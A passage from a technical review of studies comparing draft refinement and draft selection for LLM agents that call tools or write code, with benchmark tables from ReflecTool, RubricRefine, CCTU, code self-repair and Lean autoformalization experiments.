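The tool advice also improves the judge, so better candidates are only part of the explanation. With reflected cases in memory, selection added 0.75 points to the unchecked score when the verifier had no tool advice, and 5.42 points when it did. The agent does not read this advice when it drafts an action, so the drafts came from the same kind of prompt in both conditions, although better choices early in a task could have led to better drafts later. In the two-draft formula, the advice probably raised choice accuracy, q, in addition to any effect on p. Much of the gain came from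 the test with misleading questions, where selection's score rose from 47.5 to 62.5, so the result needs repeating on other tasks.

*EATS* (2026), a later study of medical agents, also found that memory can improve tool calls. In one case, an agent asked a diagnostic tool about many conditions at once and got garbled output. With a similar past case in memory, it asked a narrower question about a foreign body and got a correct answer. In another case, the agent had sent the same image twice when the question required comparing two views, and memory led it to send the right pair. These are selected examples, but a model judge also gave the tools' results higher average scores when the agent had memory.

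### Five tasks that favoured selection

The five tasks in the smaller experiments make selection look better for the 72B model than it was across the whole benchmark. In the main experiment, selection beat refinement with that model on all five tasks, by an average of 2.2 points. On the other 13 tasks, refinement led by an average of 0.5 points.

On the same five tasks, selection led by an average of 4.5 points with the 7B model, about twice its lead with the 72B model. If the benchmark had included only these tasks, the main experiment would have suggested that selection helps the weaker model more.

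The results of the smaller experiments also conflict on what happens without memory. The table above shows a tie, but when Liao and colleagues varied the number of practice tasks, selection was already ahead at the start, with about 62.5 against 58 for refinement. They concluded that selection was the better strategy even without optimisation. In another experiment, they replaced the retrieved cases with one fixed example of a solved task, and selection led by 1.65 points. The average scores in these experiments differ by several points, so the set-ups probably differed in other ways too. It is therefore unclear whether refinement has any general advantage without memory.

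The experiment with a fixed example also showed that memory could help other kinds of agent substantially. When the agents could retrieve saved cases, Reflexion rose from 56.87 to 62.20 and ReAct, which has no separate checking step, rose from 57.50 to 60.73. Refinement rose only from 59.07 to 59.76, which left it behind both. Selection still scored highest, at 63.31. For an agent with good examples of solved tasks, this form of refinement may not be worth the extra work.

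### More rewrites and more candidates

Liao and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 32. Refinement did best with a limit of two rewrites and got worse as the limit rose. Selection kept improving as the number of candidates grew, and its largest total gain was more than four points. This supports selection with Qwen2-72B more strongly than the near-tie at n = 2 does, although it comes from the five tasks that favoured selection.

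The fall in refinement's score suggests that later rewrites were worse than earlier ones. If correction and damage rates were the same in every round, accuracy would move steadily towards a limit rather than rise and then fall. The stopping rule may explain this. Refinement stops when the model leaves an action unchanged, so later rounds rewrite only the actions it keeps changing, which may be the hardest for it.

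Selection and refinement can use different amounts of computation at the same value of n. With 32 candidates, selection always takes 33 model calls per action, or up to 495 for a task with 15 actions, while refinement with a limit of 32 can stop after two calls. Selection's advantage at high n may therefore come partly from using more computation. Giving refinement a higher limit did not help, but a fairer test might use the extra calls to start several drafts, refine each one briefly, and choose among the results.

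*Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents* (2026), a study outside medicine, compared repair and sampling with the number of candidates held equal. Its agents tried to improve constraint models, which describe a problem to a solver as a set of formal rules. One agent diagnosed and repaired its candidates until it had five valid ones, which took a median of six attempts. The other sampled five candidates independently and used the same tools to test and choose among them. Repair had no clear advantage in how often it produced an improvement. The researchers expect it to help more on harder problems, where even twenty samples might not include a valid candidate. Liao and colleagues give a similar explanation, but this one concerns how hard the task is for the LLM, which can change even when the LLM stays the same.

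### Errors in individual tool calls

Most of the scores in the ReflecTool study measure final answers, so they don't show how often the verifier corrected a call or made one worse. An agent can recover from a poor call later in the task, or misread the result of a good one.

Liao and colleagues counted some clear mistakes in choosing tools, such as calling an image model when the task had no image, or a database tool when it had no database. ReAct made such a mistake in 1.44% of steps and 4.03% of tasks. The rates were 0.06% and 0.15% with refinement, and 0.02% and 0.08% with selection. Selection's lower rate is consistent with its ability to switch tools, but these mistakes were so rare under both methods that they can explain little of the difference in scores. The count also leaves out tools that would run normally but were a poor choice for the question.

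For wrong arguments, the study gives an example instead of a count. Two agents were asked whether a certain type of small liver tumour is clinically an early cancer. A Reflexion agent searched the medical library for the tumour's prognosis, found nothing useful and answered "maybe". A ReflecTool agent using selection began with the same search. After seeing the poor results, it added the words "clinically early cancer" to the query, found a paper on exactly this question and correctly answered "no". This agent was in effect revising its search with feedback from the tool, even though its verifier used selection.

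*MedCTA* (2026), a later benchmark for clinical agents, examines each step more closely, assessing whether an agent chooses suitable tools, gives them valid arguments and uses the results consistently. Its annotators wrote realistic questions and corrected model-generated sequences of tool calls, and clinical experts checked the medical reasoning. Researchers could measure correction, damage and choice accuracy directly by running both methods on such tasks with several models and recording each draft before and after checking.

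## The RubricRefine study of programs that call tools

ReflecTool compared refinement and selection with two models from one family. LeVine and colleagues compared them with seven models from four developers, on tasks where the agent writes a short program containing several tool calls. With free-form criticism, their results resemble the reversal reported for clinical agents, but when the model works from a detailed checklist, refinement does better with every model.

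### One program, one run

In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed that agents write their tool calls as Python code, which can pass one tool's output to the next or repeat a call for every item in a list. To test this, they built M3ToolEval, a benchmark of 82 hand-written tasks in five areas. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python and at most 53.7% with either of the two other formats.

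That test gave agents up to ten turns per task. LeVine and colleagues used 48 tasks and let the agent run its program only once per task. The agent could check and rewrite the program beforehand but could not try again after seeing the result. This limit suits tools that charge for each call or change a record. The tasks were 15 travel plans, 8 coded messages, 8 problems about DNA sequences and 17 trade calculations.

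LeVine and colleagues call the agents' silent errors contract violations, because the programs break rules implied by the tools' documentation. In one task, GPT-4.1 had to decode `4d4f5252`, a text whose letters had been shifted by two and then converted to hexadecimal. The correct program first converts the hexadecimal to letters, giving MORR, and then shifts each letter back by two, giving KMPP. GPT-4.1's first draft called the same two tools in the opposite order. Every call was valid, so the program would have run to the end and printed a meaningless string.

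Commercial services can also fail to report mistakes in a search. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four searches to one service, changing only the spelling and format of the filters, and the service reported success each time. With the company size written as "51,200", it found 28,417 records. With "51-200", it found 160,884, the same number as with no size filter, so it had apparently ignored the filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" gave no results.

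### A checklist for each task

RubricRefine, proposed by LeVine and colleagues, first has the model write a checklist from the task and the tool documentation. The checklist covers which tools to use, how to call them, where each value should come from and what the final output should be. For the coded message, the checklist required the program to do the conversion to letters first and pass the result to the second tool.

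The same model then marks each item as a pass or a fail, gives a reason, and scores the program out of 10. A program that lacks a required call can score at most 4, and one with any other critical fault at most 7. The first draft for the coded message scored 3. The model received the list of failed items, swapped the two calls and scored the new draft 10, so the system stopped revising and ran it. The checklist stays the same for every draft in a task.

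The study also tested simpler methods. In free-form refinement, which follows Self-Refine, the model criticises its program without a checklist. In selection, it writes five programs and picks the one it rates highest, with or without a checklist. Self-Debug runs the program and revises it if there is an error, so it breaks the one-run rule. All the refinement methods had a limit of five rounds.

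### Free-form refinement against selection

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over ten runs, with the models in order of their single-draft score.

| Model | Single draft | Free-form refinement | Selection | Self-Debug | Selection with checklist | Refinement with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 46 | 67 | 51 | 76 | 51 | 84 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 50 | 71 | 53 | 65 | 50 | 85 |
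| GPT-4.1-mini | 64 | 60 | 65 | 75 | 75 | 86 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65 | 60 | 62 | 75 | 76 | 85 |
| o3-mini | 66 | 60 | 61 | 75 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 62 | 65 | 73 | 75 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 71 | 75 | 79 | 76 | 88 |
| Mean | 62 | 64 | 62 | 74 | 69 | 86 |

Without a checklist, refinement beat selection by 16 and 18 points on the two models with the lowest single-draft scores. Selection was ahead on the other five. Liao and colleagues reported the same pattern, but LeVine and colleagues did not set out to test it, and the comparison is this report's reading of their table.

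Selection's lead over free-form refinement on the five stronger models was small, between 1 and 5 points. The standard errors were up to 2 points, so only the 4-point lead on Sonnet 4.6 was clearly larger than the variation between runs. Selection led mainly because free-form refinement lowered the scores of all five models. Compared with a single unchecked draft, selection added 1 point on GPT-4.1-mini and Sonnet 4.6 and lost 2 to 5 points on the other three.

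"Weaker" here means only a lower single-draft score on these 48 tasks. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-26B are newer than GPT-4o and may outperform it elsewhere. Their low scores come largely from travel planning, where each solved only 3% of tasks with a single draft, while the OpenAI models solved 43 to 47%. On the other 33 tasks, Gemma solved 71% and GPT-4.1-mini 72%.

Travel planning also suggests why selection did so little for these two models. If each of five drafts had an independent 3% chance of being right, at least one would be right on only 14% of tasks, and selection could solve no more than that. Refinement has no such limit, and with a checklist it raised Gemma's score on travel planning from 3% to 83%. The study does not break down the free-form results by type of task, but a shortage of correct drafts probably explains much of refinement's lead there too. In that case, the apparent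 reversal depends less on a model's general strength than on whether it ever writes a correct draft.

### What the checklist changed

With a checklist written for each task, refinement beat selection on all seven models. It led by 33 to 35 points on Qwen and Gemma and by 8 to 12 points on the others. Refinement's advantage was still larger on models with low first-attempt scores, but selection was no longer better on models with high scores.

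The checklist raised selection's score by 10 to 16 points on the four OpenAI models, which are in the middle of the table. It added only 1 point on Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, made no difference on Qwen and lowered Gemma's score by 3 points.

Sonnet's drafts may have been too alike for selection to help. If Sonnet had an independent 74% chance of solving each task in each run, the average of ten runs would have a standard error of about 2 points. The actual figure was below half a point, probably because Sonnet kept solving the same tasks and failing the same others. That would leave a judge few chances to choose a right draft over a wrong one.

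Making the checklist specific to the task also helped refinement more than selection. LeVine and colleagues compared specific checklists with a generic one, which had the same items for every task. Refinement averaged 78% with the generic checklist, and specific checklists raised the score by 4 to 12 points on every model. In selection, they changed the score by no more than 3 points. In refinement, the model can use a specific item, such as "convert the hexadecimal code before shifting the letters", to repair its program. Selection loses that information because it reduces all the items to one score.

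A simple program for checking calls was much less useful. It compared each call's arguments with the documentation but could not check whether their values suited the task. On the OpenAI models, refinement guided by this program scored 70 to 73%, a few points above a single draft. Selection guided by it scored only 54 to 57%, about ten points below a single draft, so it must often have given wrong programs higher scores than right ones.

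Finer scoring improved selection somewhat. One variant scored drafts using the probabilities the model assigned to each possible grade, so two drafts with the same top grade could still get different scores. Combining this with a checklist raised selection to 76 to 78% on three OpenAI models, still well below refinement's 85 to 86%.

### Scores for ranking and scores for stopping

LeVine and colleagues explain refinement's advantage partly by how each method uses the scores. Selection compares drafts, so a higher score has to mean a better draft across the whole scale. Refinement revises a draft whether it scores 4 or 8, so only the top score has to be reliable.

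To test this, RubricRefine compared the scores with the results of running the programs. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct draft has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. It resembles choice accuracy, q, but also compares drafts for different tasks, so a judge can raise its AUROC just by recognising which tasks are easy.

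Calibration measures whether the scores can be read as probabilities. For example, 80% of drafts that score 8 out of 10 should be right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the success rate a score implies and the actual rate, so lower is better.

| Judge | Drafts | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | From refinement | 0.796 | 0.106 |
| GPT-4.1 | From refinement | 0.764 | 0.115 |
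| Gemma-4-26B | From refinement | 0.795 | 0.165 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Sampled independently | 0.700 | 0.210 |

Gemma's middle scores were unreliable. Among drafts from refinement, about 60% of those scoring around 6 were right, but none of those scoring around 8 were. Its top score was more reliable. Among drafts that scored 10, 87% of those from refinement were right, compared with 77% of those sampled independently. On travel planning, only 13 of 135 sets of five drafts contained a program that scored 10, and the system chose a wrong program in all 13.

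These figures only partly support the argument. Even if the judge were equally good in both cases, the top score would be less reliable for independent drafts because fewer of them are right. Suppose a judge gives the top score to 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones. If 70% of the drafts are right, 91% of those with the top score will be right. If only half are right, the figure falls to 82%. LeVine and colleagues also recognise that selection failed on travel planning because almost no draft was right, which better scoring could not have fixed.

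Refinement also cannot have worked only because the top score was reliable. Qwen3.6-27B and Sonnet 4.6 never gave a first draft a 10, although about half of Qwen's single drafts and three-quarters of Sonnet's were correct. Both models therefore revised every program, and they stopped after the second draft in 97 to 99% of cases. Their scores did little to separate the programs that needed repair from those that did not. The overall gains suggest that the checklist kept the damage rate low, so that revision seldom broke a correct program even when the judge had rejected it.

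In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), checklists did help selection for open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. An agent explored a software project before writing a checklist for a code change. Using the checklist to choose among 16 drafts of the change by Qwen3-32B gave a success rate of 40.6%, compared with 37.1% for the best method that scored the drafts directly. Sixteen drafts are more likely to include a correct one than five, and exploring the project gives the checklist a better basis than documentation alone.

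### Single calls and faulty documentation

Refinement had no advantage on API-Bank, a benchmark in which the agent mostly has to make one correct call at a given point in a conversation. All four OpenAI models scored 72% with a single draft. Selection with a checklist scored 73 to 74%, and refinement with a checklist scored 68 to 70%. The better method for the same models therefore depended on the task.

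LeVine and colleagues examined 62 calls that were right in the single draft but wrong after refinement. In 69% of them, the checklist led the model to choose the wrong tool. The checklist drew on the whole conversation without showing which step the agent had reached. In 17 cases, the user needed to cancel a registration, but the checklist led the model to modify it, an action from earlier in the conversation. The generic checklist, which named no specific tools, avoided most of these errors.

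Refinement also depends on accurate documentation. In a test with GPT-4o, removing the last quarter of each tool's description cut the single-draft score from 71.3% to 37.7%, but refinement with a checklist still added 21.5 points. Refinement gave similar gains when half or three-quarters of the text was removed. The researchers then kept the descriptions but replaced the argument names with false ones, such as `arg0`. With these names, refinement lowered the score by 17.9 points (95% confidence interval 12.2 to 23.7), from 60.0% to 42.1%. The model had copied the false names into its checklist and then changed programs that had used the right names. A high score on the checklist shows that a program agrees with the documentation, which here made the program wrong.

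Faulty results from a service need a separate check after the call. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested checks on tool results that looked successful but did not answer the request. When a model judged the results without evidence about the fault, about 70% of answers were wrong, whether the agent could ignore the verdict or the system enforced it. When a quarter of results were faulty, a system that required evidence before accepting a result answered 67% of tasks, and 3.3% of its answers were wrong.

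The main results may also depend on the benchmark more than the averages show. The 15 travel tasks account for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of refinement's total gain on every model except Sonnet. The prompts for writing and scoring checklists also contain detailed rules about the benchmark's functions, including how to call `book_hotel` and `caesar_decode`. The single-draft method received some similar hints, because it used the same prompt for writing programs as refinement did. A developer with different tools would need to write new rules or do without them, and might see a smaller gain.

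AppWorld is a broader test, with nine simulated apps and 457 functions. The agent could run up to eight blocks of code per task. With refinement, the model checked each block against a new checklist before running it. Over 90 tasks with ten attempts each, refinement beat the unchecked agent by a statistically significant margin once the agent could run at least three blocks. Allowing more blocks narrowed the gap but did not close it. To get this result, the researchers had to give the model a list of the variables from earlier blocks. Without the list, revisions renamed or dropped variables and caused about twice as many failures as they fixed. This test did not include selection, so it shows only that refinement can help on AppWorld.

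### What the checks cost

For GPT-4.1 on M3ToolEval, a single draft took 1.7 seconds and 814 tokens. Refinement with a checklist took 30 seconds and 27,877 tokens, about 34 times as many, and raised the success rate from 65% to 85%. Selection with a checklist took 76.6 seconds and 53,476 tokens, and reached 76%. At the prices that LeVine and colleagues used, a task cost $0.004 with a single draft, $0.14 with refinement and $0.27 with selection.

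Refinement used less compute because it usually stopped early. About 90% or more of tasks ended by the second draft, whereas selection always wrote and scored five. On the OpenAI models, the first revision added 17 points on average and later ones added little. Selection was still improving at five drafts, so more drafts might narrow the gap, but they would also use more compute. The generic checklist is an option that uses less compute. With it, refinement solved 80% of tasks for GPT-4.1 in 14.1 seconds and with 12,748 tokens.

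Changing the judge had little effect on the success rate, which was 86.1% over three runs when Sonnet 4.6 wrote the checklists and scored GPT-4.1's programs, compared with 85.2% when GPT-4.1 did everything itself. This suggests that the gain does not depend on a model approving its own work. However, this was only one pairing, and it does not show whether a weaker judge would be good enough.

Removing parts of the checklist gave some evidence about the effect of model strength. Without the rules on how to call tools, GPT-4.1-mini lost 14.6 points and GPT-4o lost 5.8. Without the rules on choosing tools, GPT-4.1-mini lost 15.8 points and GPT-4o lost 1.2. LeVine and colleagues conclude that weaker models need more explicit guidance. But GPT-4.1-mini's single-draft score was only 3 points lower than GPT-4o's, and in this test it scored higher than GPT-4o with the full checklist. The result shows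 that models differ in how much they rely on a checklist, but these two models' scores are too similar to provide much evidence about the effect of strength.

### How well models use accurate feedback

In RubricRefine, a model has to find its own mistakes as well as repair them. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested repair more directly by giving models detailed feedback from a program. Each of its 200 tasks combines about seven of 12 types of rules, such as a limit on the number of tool calls, a required order of calls or a format for the final answer. After every step, the program tells the model which rules it has broken. The researchers used the checking code for each task only after two people in a row had approved it.

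Even with this feedback, models differed greatly in how often they corrected their violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36%, the highest rate, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57% and the other models corrected less than 60%.

The benchmark also reports two success rates. One counts only tasks solved without breaking any rule, and the other also counts tasks where the model broke a rule and then corrected itself. The difference is the share of tasks solved only after correction. These are the results for five of the nine models, with extended reasoning turned on.

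| Model | Solved with no violation (%) | Solved, including after correction (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18.17 | 24.50 | 6.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.83 | 34.17 | 19.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.00 | 18.00 | 9.00 |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.17 | 11.83 | 3.66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.67 | 21.33 | 13.66 |

GPT-5.2 was best at following the rules from the start but gained far less from correction than Opus 4.6. Kimi K2.5 and o3 had similar violation-free scores, but correction fixed nearly four times as many tasks for Kimi. First-attempt accuracy therefore predicts a model's correction rate poorly, even when the feedback is accurate.

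With extended reasoning, Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 also sometimes changed correct arguments while trying to fix others. In one task, Opus without extended reasoning adjusted its arguments after a failed search and found the answer, but with extended reasoning it changed several arguments at once, tried wrong combinations and never solved the task.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found that interventions can cause more failures than they correct, even when a judge predicts failure very accurately. They trained a small model that predicted whether an agent would fail its task with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required several searches, even the best version of this method lowered the success rate of an agent using MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5%. Qwen-3-8B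 lost 2.3 points, and GLM-4.7 was unaffected. Most of the harm came from interrupting agents in their first steps, when they were already on course for the right answer.

More detailed feedback did not reliably help. When the agent's own model explained the suspected problem, Qwen scored 54.0%, up from 49.7% with a plain warning but still below its 57.0% without any intervention. MiniMax's score fell further, from 36.7% with a plain warning to 24.7%. The models based these explanations on their own reading of their work, without a checklist or a program that tested the rules.

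Vasudev and colleagues also estimated what perfect judges could achieve on these questions. If the system intervened only when the agent was going to fail, success would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the model. If it let the agent make two complete attempts and chose a correct one whenever there was one, success would rise by 6.7 to 11.0 points. Selection had the larger potential gain for all three models, but it was compared with a form of refinement that gave the agent little information about what to fix.

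## Repairing code versus writing it afresh

Running a program is a tool call. The model sends code to a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no harm, and gets back the output, an error message or a failed test. LeVine and colleagues let most of their agents run a program only once. But code benchmarks usually allow many runs, so researchers can use them to compare repairing a failed program with writing a new one.

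In these comparisons, tests usually replace the judge. The system keeps any program that passes and tries again only after a failure. If the tests catch every error, choice accuracy, q, is 1, and the damage rate, d, is 0 because the system never revises a right program. With two attempts, the chances of success are:

success with a repair = p + (1 − p)r

success with a fresh draft = p + (1 − p)s

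Here, s is the share of failed tasks that a second, independent draft solves. It is usually lower than p because drafts of the same task tend to fail together. Repair does better when r is higher than s. A stronger model should have a higher r and a higher s, so the formulas do not show which method suits it.

Studies often use the same tests to select a program and to grade it, in which case the score measures the system's coverage. A developer with incomplete tests would sometimes accept a wrong program, so accuracy in practice would be lower with either method.

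### Repair and fresh drafts at equal budgets

Repair can look effective just because it gives the model more attempts. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) therefore compared repair with fresh sampling, allowing each the same number of programs. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter version of Code Llama. For each failed program, the model was given the error message, explained the fault and wrote a new version. They used the full test suite both to select programs and to grade them.

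On 300 problems from APPS, a benchmark that includes competition problems, repair helped GPT-4, the strongest model, most, raising its success rate by up to 8% relative to fresh sampling. GPT-3.5 gained slightly, and only with many first drafts. For Code Llama, repair mostly matched fresh sampling or did worse. Liao and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for clinical agents.

The pattern did not hold on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. There, Code Llama gained up to 10% from repair, and GPT-3.5, which was already close to a perfect score, gained up to 3%. First-attempt accuracy did not predict the benefit well either. GPT-3.5 did about equally well with fresh drafts on HumanEval and on the introductory APPS problems, but repair helped it only on HumanEval.

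The balance between first drafts and repairs also mattered. When GPT-4 wrote ten first drafts and repaired each failure once, its success rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh drafts. With two first drafts and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh drafts. Olausson and colleagues suggest that more first drafts raise the chance that at least one is close to a correct program.

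They also found that poor explanations of errors made repair less successful. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed when it explained its own errors, 20.1% when GPT-3.5 explained them, and 39.3% when GPT-4 did. On APPS, GPT-3.5's repair success rate rose from 4.7% to 11.5% with GPT-4's explanations, slightly above GPT-4's 10.8% on its own programs. The last two figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-4's failed programs may have been harder or easier to fix than GPT-3.5's. Even so, much of the stronger model's advantage in repair seems to come from finding the fault.

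GPT-4's explanations were also flawed. The researchers asked 16 people, mostly graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 failed GPT-4 programs. With their explanations, GPT-4 repaired the programs 52.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. Of 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the human ones were obviously inaccurate.

### Seven newer models

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, April 2026) tested repair on seven newer models from Meta, Alibaba and Google. Each model had up to five attempts per problem and saw its last program and the error message before each repair. Repair raised scores by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points on HumanEval and by 16.0 to 30.0 points on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems.

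These gains are measured against a single attempt. The system stopped as soon as a program passed the tests, and the same tests graded it, so repair could not lower a score. Some of the gain also came from fixing formatting problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval partly because its written reasoning sometimes kept the software from extracting the code in its first answer.

On HumanEval, the models fixed about 77% of name errors, such as a call to an undefined function, but only about 45% of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives the wrong output. A name error identifies the fault, while an assertion error may show that the program is wrong without showing why.

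Arimbur compared repair with five independent drafts for four of the models. In both cases, a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests.

| Model | First attempt (%) | Repair (%) | Fresh drafts (%) | Repair tokens | Fresh-draft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 76.8 | 79.9 | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 89.6 | 86.0 | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 112,000 | 231,000 |
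| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 102,000 | 223,000 |

Arimbur concludes that repair becomes more competitive as models get stronger, because stronger models make better use of error messages. The weakest model did better with fresh drafts, and the other three did at least as well with repair. But among those three, repair's lead shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, and Qwen3 did equally well with both methods.

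The differences are also small, only four to six problems out of 164. Arimbur ran Llama 3.3 70B twice with the same repair prompt, and after two repairs it solved 90.9% of problems in one run and 87.8% in the other. This 3.1-point gap between runs is larger than repair's 2.4-point lead for this model.

Repair included error messages and used a temperature of 0, so the model gave its most likely answer each time. Fresh sampling used a temperature of 0.8 and no error messages. Arimbur acknowledges that the comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of temperature. The low temperature could have held back weaker models in particular. If a model returns its failed program unchanged, the next prompt is the same as the last, and at temperature 0 the model will usually give the same answer again.

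Repair used fewer tokens for all four models, mainly because it stopped at the first passing program, while fresh sampling always produced five drafts. For Llama 3.3 70B, one draft of every problem used about 46,000 tokens. If fresh sampling had also stopped at the first passing program, with 83% of problems solved on the first draft and all the rest needing five, it would have used about 78,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

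### A placebo for feedback

A fairer comparison keeps the temperature and stopping rule the same and changes only the model's input for the next attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, July 2026) makes this comparison with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on MBPP+, a set of 378 Python problems with more thorough tests than the original MBPP.

Each model first wrote one program at temperature 0. If the program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts at temperature 0.8 under one of four conditions. In blind resampling, it saw only the original problem. In the placebo condition, it also saw its failed program and a note that the program was wrong. In the feedback condition, it saw the failed program with a failing input, the expected output and the actual output. In the reflection condition, it saw the same feedback and had to explain the fault before rewriting.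 The same tests were used to decide when to stop and to grade the result.

| Problems solved (%) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Blind resampling | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Placebo | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Feedback | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Showing the two smaller models the failed program made them less likely to succeed. The placebo scored 6.1 points lower than blind resampling at 1.5B and 6.9 points lower at 3B, and both differences were statistically significant. At 7B, no condition differed significantly from blind resampling. Reflection had the highest score, by 0.8 points, but used 2.5 times as many output tokens.

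The content of the feedback had no detectable benefit at any model size. Scores with feedback were 0 to 2.6 points higher than scores with the placebo, and none of these differences was significant. The feedback quoted inputs from the tests that graded the programs, which could only have helped the models that saw it.

At 1.5B, whether feedback appears to help depends on the baseline. Repair with feedback scored 12.2 points higher than a single attempt. But of the 164 problems the model failed at first, it solved 46 and blind resampling solved 69, so s was higher than r in the notation above.

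Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, where a model stays too close to its previous answer. When the models saw their failed program, 33 to 68% of their next attempts were nearly identical to it, compared with 2 to 14% under blind resampling. The longer prompt was probably not the cause, because adding two solved examples from other tasks had no significant effect on first attempts.

The harm also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a different model family. The placebo lowered the 1.3B version's score by 13.8 points and the 6.7B version's by 4.5 points. Both drops were significant. Across six set-ups, the drop shrank as first-attempt accuracy rose, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation is still about 0.92 without the 1.3B model, which was by far the weakest. However, five or six data points are too few to establish a general rule.

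Verma suggests that stronger models are anchored about as strongly as weaker ones, but to better programs, so anchoring hurts them less. Arimbur's explanation is instead that stronger models learn more from error messages. Less harm from anchoring would by itself let repair catch up with fresh sampling, but not overtake it. Repair can do better only if the failed program or the feedback gives the model something useful.

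### Translating proofs into Lean

*Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2026) compared the methods on a related task, translating ordinary mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The models had to translate a theorem and its proof into Lean, whose checker returns error messages much as a Python sandbox does.

A valid Lean proof can still prove the wrong theorem, so Lean alone could not select the best draft. The researchers combined the result of Lean's check with ratings from GPT-4.1-mini on whether the translation kept the original logic, represented the mathematics correctly and was well written. Drafts that Lean rejected scored close to zero. The researchers used the same score to select the drafts and to grade them.

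For refinement, a model wrote six versions in sequence, seeing the errors Lean reported each time, and the system kept the best one. For selection, the model wrote eight independent drafts. DeepSeek-Prover and Goedel-Prover are small models trained to write Lean proofs, while GPT-5.4 is a much larger general model. The table shows average scores out of 100 on miniF2F, a set of 244 olympiad-level problems, and ProofNet, a set of 186 undergraduate problems.

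| Model | miniF2F: first draft | Refinement | Selection | ProofNet: first draft | Refinement | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-7B | 32.2 | 44.7 | 68.8 | 7.8 | 12.2 | 25.9 |
| Goedel-Prover-8B | 39.1 | 57.5 | 66.2 | 9.9 | 19.9 | 27.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 26.8 | 51.9 | 45.2 | 9.0 | 19.5 | 14.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that selection suits less capable models and refinement suits more capable ones. Selection had two more drafts to choose from, which may explain part of its lead with the small provers, but GPT-5.4 still did better with refinement. On a stricter measure, the share of translations with a perfect score, GPT-5.4 did equally well with both methods on miniF2F, at 32.8%.

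GPT-5.4 is the more capable model in general, but its first drafts had the lowest average score on miniF2F. If strength means first-attempt accuracy on the task, refinement suited the weakest model there, as Liao and colleagues reported. If it means general ability, refinement suited the stronger model instead.

The models also made different kinds of mistake. On miniF2F, Lean accepted 31% of GPT-5.4's first drafts, but the drafts scored 81% when GPT-4.1-mini graded how well they kept the original logic. Lean accepted more of the provers' first drafts, 50% for DeepSeek-Prover and 65% for Goedel-Prover, but both scored only about 47% for logic. Many of GPT-5.4's mistakes were therefore in the Lean code, where error messages could help, while the provers more often changed the theorem's meaning, which Lean cannot detect. By the sixth version, Lean's acceptance rate had risen to 55% for GPT-5.4,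 stayed the same for DeepSeek-Prover and fallen to 56% for Goedel-Prover.

### Model strength or better feedback

Together, these studies give some support to the opposite of the reversal in ReflecTool. Small models often did better with fresh drafts, and larger ones often did as well or better with repair. This resembles the second worked example, in which the correction rate rises quickly with model strength. But the evidence for larger models is weaker, because Arimbur's differences are small and GPT-5.4 differs from the two provers in training as well as size.

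The tests also prevent the kind of damage that free-form criticism did to the stronger models in the RubricRefine study. In the code studies, the process ends once a program passes, and in the Lean study the system can return to an earlier version. A strong model can therefore benefit from repair in these studies and still be harmed by it when it has to judge its own tool calls without running them.

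Feedback quality explains another part of the pattern. Code Llama repaired four times as many programs with GPT-4's explanations as with its own. Arimbur also found that asking a model to reason about the error before fixing it increased the gain from two repairs by 5.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 3.6 points for Qwen3 32B, but only 1.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts ran in separate sessions, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

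Verma's results seem to conflict with this, since feedback made no detectable difference. But Verma's models received raw test results and had to work out the cause of each failure themselves, while GPT-4 explained the cause to Code Llama. Small models may be able to follow a good diagnosis but not produce one. If so, model strength matters mainly because stronger models diagnose errors better, and a developer could get some of that benefit by using a stronger model only to explain failures. Testing this would require models across a wide range of sizes, with the same temperature, a placebo and the same explanations for each.

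### Choosing between repair and a fresh start

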